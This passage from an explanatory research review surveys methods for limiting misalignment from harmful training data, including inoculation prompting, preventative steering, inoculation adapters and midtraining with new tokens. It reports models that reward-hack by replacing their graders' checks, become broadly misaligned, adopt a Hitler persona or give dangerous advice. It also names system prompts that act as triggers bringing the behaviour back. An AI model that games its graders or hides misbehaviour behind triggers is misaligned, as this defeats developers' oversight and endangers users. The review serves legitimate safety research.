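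The experiment still doesn't show that bad examples protect models, because the safety text contained both unsafe drafts and their corrections, and no copy was trained on the drafts alone. The three random seeds covered only fine-tuning and later stages, so they don't show how much the final batch's effect would vary if the team repeated the pretraining. Even correction or labelling may work only up to a certain dose. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), misalignment could rise again when labelled descriptions of misbehaviour exceeded 300 million tokens.

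Late documents in which an AI chooses the misaligned action made models worse in one experiment, while late harmful drafts with critiques made them more robust in the other. This suggests that late text has a strong influence, for better or worse, and that the direction depends on whether the text presents the bad behaviour as an example to follow.

### Resistance to later harmful training

A model that is easier to align might also be easier to misalign. If toxic text gives a model a clean direction for toxicity, an attacker could use that direction to make the model more toxic as easily as a developer can use it to reduce toxicity. Li and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't train their models on harmful data after pretraining.

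*Alignment Pretraining* includes such a challenge test. The team fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. One model had been pretrained on plain web text, one on web text without content about AI, one with documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining, and one with documents about aligned AI throughout. All four became broadly misaligned on all three datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Even the model trained on documents about aligned AI, which was by far the best aligned before the test, recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

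Early exposure therefore did not provide the kind of vaccine that someone publishing a model's weights would need. The test can't rule out a small protective effect, since it used only one model of each kind and the rates differed without a clear pattern. After harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of programming tasks and multiple-choice questions, each model still had about the same misalignment rate as at the end of post-training.

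An experiment by Askin and colleagues points towards priming, although in a highly artificial setting. They trained very small models from scratch on sequences from an invented language in which every question had two valid answers. In one type of task, for example, the valid answers were the last item in a sequence and the first. The team called one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", and made 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the pretraining examples misaligned. They then trained each model to give the aligned answer everywhere, and finally gave it eight training steps on misaligned answers to one type of task in one subject.

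On the easiest task, previous exposure made little difference: misaligned answers spread to 15–18% of other questions at every share of harmful pretraining data. On the hardest task, they spread to about 7% of other questions at the lowest share and 15% at the highest. Differences in how much fine-tuning changed the models' answers on the trained task don't explain this rise, because the rate on other questions still grew from 20% to 37% of the rate on the trained task.

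If real models behaved the same way, more bad text in pretraining would make later harmful training spread further. But the lowest share was 32.5%, so the experiment has no zero dose and can't show whether a small amount protects. The team seems to have trained one model per share. They measured the rate of misaligned answers after the last stage without subtracting the rate before it, so some of the rise could come from misaligned answers that alignment training had failed to remove. Neither answer was harmful in itself, so there was no concept like toxicity that the model could learn better with more exposure. Askin and colleagues say the question is still open for natural language.

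### From pretraining to fine-tuning

These results give the developer with 200 bad customer-support answers little reason for reassurance. If the answers average 40 tokens, they total 8,000 tokens. The smallest dose that Li and colleagues tested was about a billion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much, and it took effect while the model was still forming its basic concepts. Pretraining on the open web already exposes a model to a great deal of abuse and bad advice, so a few thousand more tokens are unlikely to teach it anything new about either.

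Harmful data in fine-tuning also comes at a different point in the order of training. In the 4chan experiment, the exposed model was more toxic than the clean one until the team steered, instructed or preference-trained it. A developer who fine-tunes a model and ships it straight away skips that step, and so would get the harm without the benefit. Preference training after fine-tuning may not remove the harm either. The documents about misaligned AI that came late in training increased misalignment, post-training did not remove the increase, and fine-tuning data comes even later.

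Harmful text in pretraining also differs from harmful text in fine-tuning in who is speaking. A 4chan post teaches a model how an abusive stranger writes, while a bad answer in a fine-tuning set teaches it that the assistant gives such answers. According to the persona account of emergent misalignment, learning this about the assistant causes the misalignment. The synthetic documents about AI fall somewhere in between because they describe an AI's behavior from the outside.

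The 4chan result gives developers who pretrain their own models a reason to check how a toxicity filter affects the finished assistant before relying on it, but not a reason to abandon all filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats left models ignorant of the subject, and that later tampering did not easily undo this. It also reports that filters for toxicity and for compliance with harmful requests have worked less well. This is likely because a model can't easily reconstruct technical facts it never read, but needs very little special knowledge to insult someone.

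## Inoculation prompting, or training on bad behaviour that has been requested

A model can learn different things from the same bad answer, depending on the request that came before it. For a second control in their insecure-code experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but rewrote the users' messages so that each one asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason. One user, for example, needed vulnerable code to show students in a course on secure programming. Models trained on this educational set did not become broadly misaligned, although every example contained insecure code, as in the original set.

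Betley and colleagues suggested that the results differed because of what the examples imply about the assistant. An assistant that slips security holes into code unasked may well be malicious, but a benign assistant could supply them to a teacher who asks for them, so training on the educational examples should do little to strengthen a malicious persona.

In October 2025, two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) presented a general method based on the same principle. The developer trains the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, and leaves the instruction out after training.

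### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model Python from a set of solved problems, but each solution is a cheat written only to pass the problem's single test. For example, if the test checks that a function returns 6 for the list [1, 2, 3], the solution returns 6 for any list. The developer can inoculate the model in four steps.

1. Write an instruction that asks for the cheating, for example for code that passes the given test and fails on every other input.
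2. Insert the instruction into every training request, and leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model on the altered examples.
4. Remove the instruction and give the model ordinary requests.

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, using training data in which every solution cheated. The inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same solutions without the instruction to cheat. With two of the four instructions, they also solved more problems than the original model, probably because the cheating solutions were still examples of valid Python in the right format.

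The team also tried three other combinations of a useful skill and a bad habit.

| Skill to learn | Habit to avoid | Instruction during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews | Rating a review highly because it mentions ambiance | Reviews about ambiance have higher ratings | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Most such instructions reduced agreement, usually at a small cost in skill |
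| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insulting the other person | Write a very mean reply | Four of five instructions reduced insults |

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained only harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. All three made the model broadly misaligned when the system prompt was left out of training, but including it almost eliminated the misalignment.

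However, inoculated models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the system prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice and not security holes. A developer who measured only the misalignment rate would conclude that the method had worked and could ship vulnerable software.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three smaller models, each with 6.9 billion weights, two of which had undergone pretraining meant to improve their alignment. Harmful fine-tuning gave all three a misalignment rate of 6.6–7.3%, and a strong inoculation prompt cut that to 0.2–0.3%. Alignment pretraining provided no visible protection, as in the challenge test in *Alignment Pretraining*, but it didn't interfere with the inoculation.

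### Why the model's default changes less

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights most when the model initially gave the training answers a low probability. In the simplest case, where a model chooses between a cheating answer and an honest one, the strength of an update from a cheating example is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives to the cheating answer. If an instruction to cheat raises *p* from 1% to 90%, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so the same example changes the weights about a tenth as much.

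Wichers and colleagues built a simple model on this idea. Let *B* be the level of a trait before training, under an ordinary prompt, and *E* its level before training when the prompt includes the instruction. Let *D* be its level in the training data. If training succeeds, it moves the model from *E* to *D* whenever the instruction is present. Some fraction *k* of that change carries over to ordinary prompts, so the trait's level there after training is

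*A* = *B* + *k*(*D* − *E*).

If the instruction already produces as much of the trait as the data contain, *E* equals *D* and the default doesn't change. Suppose a bad habit and a useful skill both start at 10 out of 100, both are at 90 in the data, and no instruction brings out the skill. The values of *E* and *k* below are invented.

| Added to the training prompts | *E* for the bad habit | *k* | Bad habit afterwards | Skill afterwards |
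|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Weak request for the habit | 50 | 1 | 50 | 90 |
| Strong request for the habit | 90 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong request for the habit | 90 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |

The formula predicts that instructions that elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training will protect better. Wichers and colleagues tested this by comparing how strongly each candidate instruction elicited the behaviour with how well it protected the model when used in training. The correlation was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for insults, and 0.57 for both agreement with wrong answers and cheating on code (in a different model, Mixtral). A developer can measure elicitation without a training run, so it is a useful way to choose an instruction.

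It is only a rough guide, though. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against agreement with wrong answers, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. In Qwen-2-7B, none of the instructions elicited cheating before training, but they still protected the model. The formula can explain this only if *k* was low, which would also have reduced what the model learned about Python.

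An instruction can also suppress a trait the developer wants. In another test, the team trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model learned the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. A model told to be playful tends to sound empathetic too, so the instruction raised *E* for both traits.

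Tan and colleagues have direct evidence that the meaning of the instruction matters. When they trained a model on insecure code, a system prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the assistant's code prevented emergent misalignment, but a placebo prompt with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. They also taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob writes in Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model about as well as an explicit instruction to write in Spanish, which the prompt could not have done before the model learned the association. A similar test with Alice, who writes in capital letters, showed a weaker effect.

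The original theory was that a model trained with the instruction stays obedient, because it is doing what the prompt asks. One member of the Wichers project gave up that view in the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. He or she now thinks that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so fitting the data does not require strengthening a bad persona. This is consistent with the formula, in which training under the instruction reduces the trait if *E* is higher than *D*. Some of that reduction should carry over to ordinary prompts.

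### What any fixed sentence achieves

In the invented example, the irrelevant sentence halves the bad habit even though it doesn't request that habit. A model can tie everything it learns to a sentence that appears in every training prompt, so removing the sentence removes part of the learning, whatever the sentence was about. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested how much of the published effect comes from this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*.

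They repeated seven experiments from the two original papers, mostly with small Qwen models, and added irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that Venus spins clockwise. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt reduced emergent misalignment significantly, while only one of two inoculation prompts worked. Even training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with another neutral one lowered the misalignment rate. But in the Spanish and capital-letters experiment, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise better.

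Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that no single sentence marked the training examples. This usually restored the wanted trait, which the fixed prompt had suppressed, but it often also restored much of the unwanted trait. On insecure code, paraphrasing removed the protection completely.

They conclude that inoculation is real but that some studies overstate it. Each of their conditions used one training run, so the result for any particular prompt could be a fluke. Tan and colleagues' placebo had no effect in GPT-4.1, and inoculation outperformed placebo prompts in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*. Both results support the view that the request adds something. A fair experiment needs an irrelevant prompt as a control and must measure both the wanted skill and the bad habit. In the invented example, a weak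 request and an irrelevant sentence both leave the habit at 50 and differ only in the skill column.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

The instruction to behave badly doesn't change the training answers in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it makes the model cheat more often, and the grader rewards the cheating. Inoculation may therefore raise the dose of harmful data in reinforcement learning.

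In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products. The models learned to exploit faulty graders, and this hacking led to broader misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable substantially reduced the broader misalignment. The Anthropic study also found that after a later round of ordinary safety training, models were still misaligned in some contexts.

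Anthropic has since put the method into production. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites two of the company's risk reports from that year. One describes inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, and the other its use as a backup measure against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview.

Experiments on smaller models have instead tested whether an inoculated model still hacks after training. *Steering RL Training* gave Qwen3-4B programming problems and the name of the function that would check its answers. The model could replace the check by writing its own function with that name. It hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time before training and succeeded 79% of the time afterwards. Inoculation gave modest protection on average, but results varied widely between runs. Once the instruction was removed, some models rarely hacked,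 and others hacked almost as much as models trained without it. The instruction that protected best also reduced programming skill the most.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar result for coding tasks. Without any countermeasure, the hacking rate reached 49.8% under the system prompt used in training. After inoculation, it ranged from 23.3% to 45.1% across four system prompts, with a stated uncertainty of 10 to 17 points either way. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, two Qwen models hacked almost 100% of the time during training when an instruction pointed out the loophole, and almost never without that instruction.

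The wording of the instruction may explain some of this variation. A model asked only to pass the tests has to discover the trick, whereas a description of the loophole fully accounts for the trick. Some instructions are also meant to change what hacking implies about the model. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), one instruction tells the model that hacking will help researchers find weak spots in the training tasks and counts as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

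The weak results for hacking itself are consistent with Anthropic's finding. *Steering RL Training* points out that MacDiarmid and colleagues did not test whether their inoculated models had learned to hack under ordinary prompts, and that the Qwen experiment did not test for broader misalignment. A model could keep the narrow behaviour without the broader misalignment, as Tan and colleagues' insecure-code models did. The researcher Vili Kohonen therefore argues that developers should use inoculation to limit how bad behaviour generalises, but should not rely on it to prevent reward hacking.

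If a developer can detect hacking, penalising it is a better option. When the Qwen team used a perfect detector to penalise every hack, hacking stayed near zero, and the model became better at programming than one trained without the loophole. Hacking also stayed at zero when the team assigned penalties using a simple classifier that read the model's activations and was right only 80% of the time during training.

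### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

If inoculation ties bad behaviour to an instruction, similar instructions may trigger it, much as Python formatting did in models trained on diluted insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues first tested this with the educational-code control, training seven copies of GPT-4.1 on it and asking the eight standard questions. The misalignment rate was near zero, as Betley and colleagues had found. When the questions were placed inside a message from someone preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%, even though that person said the answer would contain no deliberate errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under both prompts. The class message had little effect on GPT-4o, which had a rate of 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

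The team found more triggers in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. These models gave misaligned answers under the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a harmless instruction that an operator might easily write in good faith. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers under this prompt.

An instruction can even trigger the behaviour it forbids. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The 90 questions shared an unusual answer format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt used that format. The team then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".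 Inoculation failed in one of them, but most of the others almost never claimed to be Hitler without the system prompt. When the prompt was restored, they did so almost 100% of the time. They also did so at a substantial rate when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back. The choice of prompt therefore affects both how many triggers remain and how well the model behaves when none is present.

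Reinforcement learning might leave fewer triggers, because the model trains on answers that it wrote itself under the instruction and was therefore already more likely to produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write confidently wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 on each set with the same prompt. When the prompt was present at test time, the model trained on GPT-4.1's own answers gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the model trained on Qwen's. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt triggered no misaligned answers in the model trained on its own answers.

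Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on its own answers also helped considerably, but the same method did not help Qwen3-32B. Including the written reasoning that led to each answer also reduced the triggered misalignment, but again did not remove it. Anthropic's production training has both features, so it may leave fewer triggers than most of these experiments did, but there is no reason to assume it leaves none.

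Similar wording doesn't fully predict which prompts will act as triggers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice, using "malicious, evil assistant" as the inoculation prompt. The smaller model's misalignment rate averaged 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt, although some of that increase may just be the model following an instruction to be malicious.

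The team then tried many other system prompts, recorded the model's activations just before it answered, and compared them with the average activations on the inoculated training examples. The closer the match, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, which studied a habit of writing in capital letters, activations predicted the triggers equally well, but text similarity did not predict them at all.

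This could help a developer decide which prompts to test, since comparing activations takes less work than collecting and judging thousands of answers. Kwon and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation, in one family of models. They also chose the network layer with the highest correlation, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

A user can also bring the behaviour back on purpose, by typing the instruction. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, try to narrow the triggers by adding good examples under a variety of other prompts, so that the model learns when not to misbehave. Africa and Holmes found that this worked better than ordinary inoculation. But when a user typed the original instruction, 12% to 32% of the answers were still misaligned in the tests that could show an effect. (Adapters and special tokens that users cannot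 type address this problem.)

Wichers and colleagues found that two of six inoculated models also became more willing to follow bad instructions. One of the two complied more often with unrelated harmful requests as well. They suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

### A vaccine, a low dose, or neither

Inoculation prompting is not evidence for hormesis. In most of these experiments, every example showed the bad behaviour, and the same examples did harm without the instruction. Training on inoculated harmful data also did not generally give better results than training on no harmful data. In the restaurant experiment, the best instruction recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost to the misleading reviews. A lower dose did help on the coding task. When half of the solutions were correct, all the instructions produced models that did better than the untrained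 one, compared with two of four when every solution was a cheat.

The comparison with a vaccine fits better because the developer alters the harmful material before using it, by changing the request paired with each bad answer. Like a vaccine, inoculation can also be specific, protecting only against the behaviour requested. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers by asking for praise during training, the model praised users less but still agreed with their wrong answers.

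Unlike a vaccine, which is given before infection, the inoculation prompt has to be present in the harmful training examples themselves. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. measured what a model learned from the inoculated data, but they did not then train it on bad behaviour that nobody had requested, which would have tested whether it had become resistant. The formula gives little reason to expect that it would have, because without the instruction the bad answers would be about as improbable as before, and training would change the weights just as much.

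The behaviour also remains in the model. Kwon and colleagues' smaller model had learned both the behaviour and when to show it. Such behaviour is more like the chickenpox virus than a vaccine, because the virus stays dormant in nerve cells after the illness and can return decades later as shingles.

The Hitler experiment comes closest to a low dose, since the 90 answers made up 2.9% of the examples. They were enough to create the persona under a matching cue, which is evidence for priming, and the inoculation prompt limited it. A developer with 200 bad customer-support answers could try an inoculation prompt without knowing which answers are bad. Wichers and colleagues added their instructions to entirely good data and found no significant loss of skill, although one model became worse at following instructions.

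The developer would still have to know what was wrong with the answers, because the instruction has to describe it. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes a case in which the only instruction that worked borrowed heavily from the prompt that generated the bad data. No such prompt exists for 200 stray answers. If some are rude, others are out of date and a few are dangerous, one instruction may not cover them all, and a developer who knew enough to write a separate instruction for each could correct them instead.

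## Exposure through steering vectors, adapters and quarantined data

An inoculation prompt works poorly when words can't bring out the bad behaviour before training, and once the model is in use, anyone can type the same words. Researchers have therefore supplied bad behaviour during training in other ways, such as adding a vector to the model's activations, attaching a removable set of weights, or inventing a token that users cannot type. Raza and colleagues propose "vaccine doses" of labelled false claims, which also expose a model to bad material in a controlled form.

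### Preventative steering

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, introduced preventative steering. The developer adds a direction representing an unwanted trait, such as malice, to the model's internal activations throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), by Riché, Tan and colleagues, describes the method step by step and uses it as a baseline.

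1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and 50 questions likely to bring the trait out.
2. The original model answers each question ten times under each prompt, which gives 5,000 answers. A judge scores them, and the researchers keep the pairs of coherent answers in which one shows the trait and the other doesn't.
3. At one layer, the researchers average the activations over the answers that show the trait, and subtract the average over the answers that don't. The mean difference across the five prompt pairs is the trait vector *v*.
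4. During fine-tuning, they replace the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv* for every token, where *α* is the steering strength.
5. After fine-tuning, they stop adding the vector.

Like an inoculation prompt, the vector supplies the trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the model's weights to change.

The inventors compare this to a vaccine, because the model receives a dose of the trait in training and shows less of it later. The comparison is loose, since a vaccine causes a lasting change in the immune system, whereas the vector makes a change in the weights unnecessary. Thyroid hormone tablets are a closer parallel, because a patient who takes them produces less of the hormone.

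In the original experiments, preventative steering suppressed unwanted traits in models trained on data that normally produces them, and accuracy on the MMLU exam was largely unchanged. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, then tried the method on true statements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, each in 20 question-and-answer versions. They suspected that this would also teach the model to hallucinate (state invented claims as fact), because nothing in its earlier training distinguishes a new true fact from an invented one.

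Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. With preventative steering at a strength of 1.25, hallucination stayed at its original level and accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the vector after ordinary fine-tuning also brought hallucination down to that level, but accuracy fell to 37%. Chen and Arditi call the loss of accuracy from preventative steering minor, although the model got about 140 fewer of the 1,000 facts right than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

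They also steered the model while it trained on data that don't produce the traits, such as correct medical answers. Hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) then fell from their normal levels to about zero. Training has to counteract the vector, and this effect remains after the vector is removed. The formula for inoculation prompting, *A* = *B* + *k*(*D* − *E*), predicts the drop. If the model (*B*) and the clean data (*D*) both show a trait at 20, the vector raises it to 60 (*E*), and half of any change carries over (*k* = 0.5), the final level (*A*) is 20 + 0.5 × (20 − 60) = 0.

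Both models trained on the same clean data, so this is a benefit over a proper control, but the dose was a vector rather than a set of harmful examples. Chen and Arditi measured side effects only on MMLU, so they may have missed others. A model with no sycophancy might, for instance, contradict users who are right.

The clean-data result matters to a developer who can't find the 200 bad answers among 10,000, because steering doesn't require labeling individual examples. The developer would still have to know which trait to steer towards. The experiment also compared datasets that produce a trait with datasets that don't, so it doesn't show how steering would work on a dataset with 2% bad answers.

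### Side effects on refusals

High accuracy on MMLU doesn't show that a model still refuses dangerous requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested refusal by fine-tuning three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, varying the steering strength from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. They measured safety mainly by the attack success rate on HarmBench, the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

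Without steering, fine-tuning raised the taught trait to between 89% and 100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained at the highest steering strength and how attack success changed.

| Model | Trait | Trait at strength 3 | Attack success at 0 | Attack success at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
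| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against hallucination barely reduced hallucination in Llama but cut attack success by almost two-thirds. Most of the fall in attack success happened at steering strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. MMLU accuracy varied by at most about five points across strengths in any model, so lost ability doesn't explain the change.

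Tang and colleagues suggest that the trait vectors overlap with the model's tendency to refuse. Prompts that discourage hallucination probably produce answers that admit ignorance or decline to guess, so the hallucination vector may contain a general willingness to answer. If the vector supplies that willingness during training, the model's own refusals would stay more intact. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had also made the models far more compliant than fine-tuning on the sycophancy data, so steering may mostly have prevented damage from fine-tuning.

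In the sycophancy results, whether steering appears to make a model safer depends on the benchmark. In the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench ended at its starting level, while the score on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement. Compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

Hallucination was also much harder to suppress than in the new-facts experiment, even in the same Qwen model. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true facts, while Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on data that taught hallucination. A steering strength of 1.25 is therefore not the same dose in every experiment, and neither is "5% bad data".

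In Llama, attack success under hallucination steering fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0% at 3. Tang and colleagues trained one model at each strength, and they caution that this limits any claim about the curve's shape. The rise might disappear with a different random seed. If the rise is real, it would mean that a developer can apply too much of the countermeasure. It would not be evidence about low doses of harmful data, because the amount of harmful data was the same at every strength.

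### Inoculation adapters

A fixed vector is a crude way to supply a complicated behaviour. Riché and colleagues, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, use a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. They train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns the real task. During this training, the weights are

*W* + *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ + *B*ₜ*A*ₜ,

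where *W* is the original weight matrix, *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ the frozen inoculation adapter and *B*ₜ*A*ₜ the task adapter. The developer then discards the inoculation adapter and releases *W* + *B*ₜ*A*ₜ.

In one of their nine experiments, the team used task data made up of dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted Qwen2.5-7B to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat conversations that another model had rewritten to make the assistant malicious. These conversations contained no advice from the task data. Adapters trained on rewritten task data worked no better, so a developer could prepare one adapter and reuse it.

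The comparison conditions included the original model, training on harmless versions of the task data or on the harmful data without protection, inoculation prompting, and preventative steering. Averaged over the nine experiments, the adapters suppressed the unwanted trait more than prompting or steering did, but they also suppressed more of the wanted one. Versions with a gate that learns when to turn down the frozen adapter kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of any advantage is uncertain.

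Adapters have the clearest advantage over inoculation prompts on behaviour that no prompt can elicit. Riché and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 French answers encoded with a cipher, in which the first letter of each word moves 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8, and so on. "Oui" becomes "vcr". The model couldn't write in this cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt couldn't elicit it, and training under the prompt still taught the model the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its training answers never contained an unencoded French word. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce any under an inoculation prompt.

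Two control adapters served a similar purpose to the irrelevant prompts that Riché and Warncke tried. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave some, but much less than one trained on the relevant trait. Most of the effect therefore depends on what the adapter contains, although models again seem to tie part of what they learn to anything present throughout training.

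Removing the adapter also leaves fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting does. The basic adapter added none in the three experiments that tested for them, while the more heavily gated version added some. An automated auditor that searched for harmful prompts over many conversations also found no new ones for the basic adapter. However, directly asking for the bad behaviour still produced it, as it did to a lesser extent even after training on harmless data.

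An independent test by Africa and Holmes had less favourable results. They applied inoculation adapters to extreme-sports advice in three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In two of the models, the adapters reduced misalignment when a prompt requested dangerous advice, but they also erased the trait the models were supposed to learn, which was adding historical background.

### Inoculation midtraining

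The method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* starts before post-training. The team, led by Geodesic Research, gave a model a new token and wrote documents that explained it. In these documents, the token names a special mode in which AI systems give dangerous advice, deceive people or help malicious users, though they otherwise behave well. In one, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends taking ibuprofen and waiting a few days. A note adds that outside the special mode, the AI would have told the user to contact the emergency services.

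The team trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA on 300 million tokens each of these documents and ordinary text. They then trained it to chat on 200,000 normal conversations, and finally on 18,447 examples of risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the new token in every system prompt. They tested the model without the token, on new advice questions and on six broader tests of misalignment. To see whether it would keep harmless habits, they repeated the last stage with the answers rewritten in German, in capital letters and in two other styles. The model largely kept them.

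The main control model was not trained on the special documents but used the same system prompts, with the token spelled out as ordinary text. The table compares this control with the midtrained model under four test prompts.

| Model | Test prompt | Misaligned, advice questions | Misaligned, broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "You are an AI assistant." | 49% | 41% |
| Midtrained | "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
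| Midtrained | The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Midtrained | The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Midtrained | The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The last row uses the ordinary English word "quarantine" instead of the special token. The team had kept that word out of the special documents, so the model must have inferred the token's meaning from context. A user who happens to type the word removes all of the protection on advice questions and most of it on the broader tests. Before the risky-advice training, the same four prompts produced misaligned answers at most 2% of the time. With the real token in the prompt, misalignment rose to roughly the control's level under that prompt, so the method hides the behaviour but doesn't remove it.

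Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the advice questions and about equally well on the broader tests. Other controls used documents in which the token made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect. These harmless documents cut misalignment by an average of 9 points on the advice questions and 13 on the broader tests, compared with 32 and 20 for the documents about unsafe AI. So about two-thirds of the benefit on the broader tests didn't require any bad behaviour in the documents.

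Africa and Holmes used a similar token to confine the bad behaviour more tightly. They trained the token on about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers while the model was frozen, used it alone as the system prompt during harmful fine-tuning, and deleted it before release. When a user then asked for the bad behaviour in English, at most 8% of answers were misaligned in the informative tests, less than after inoculation with an English prompt. The method failed to stop models from agreeing with wrong answers or writing abusive replies. Africa and Holmes think the midtraining version did worse because it lacked the step that binds the behaviour to the token during fine-tuning, but its risky-advice training did include the token. A more likely cause is that the midtraining team put the token inside English sentences. When Africa and Holmes put their own token in an English sentence, part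 of what the model learned became tied to the sentence.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, with a judge that rewarded dangerous advice. Without protection, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. The model midtrained on all three kinds of unsafe behaviour showed almost no misalignment in any run when tested without the token, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. During this training, some models added excuses to their answers. They couldn't write the token, so one attributed its dangerous advice about a seizure to "elcome mode". The researchers gave such answers no reward.

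That success did not carry over reliably to other settings. Prompting did better when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions. The same recipe was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one.

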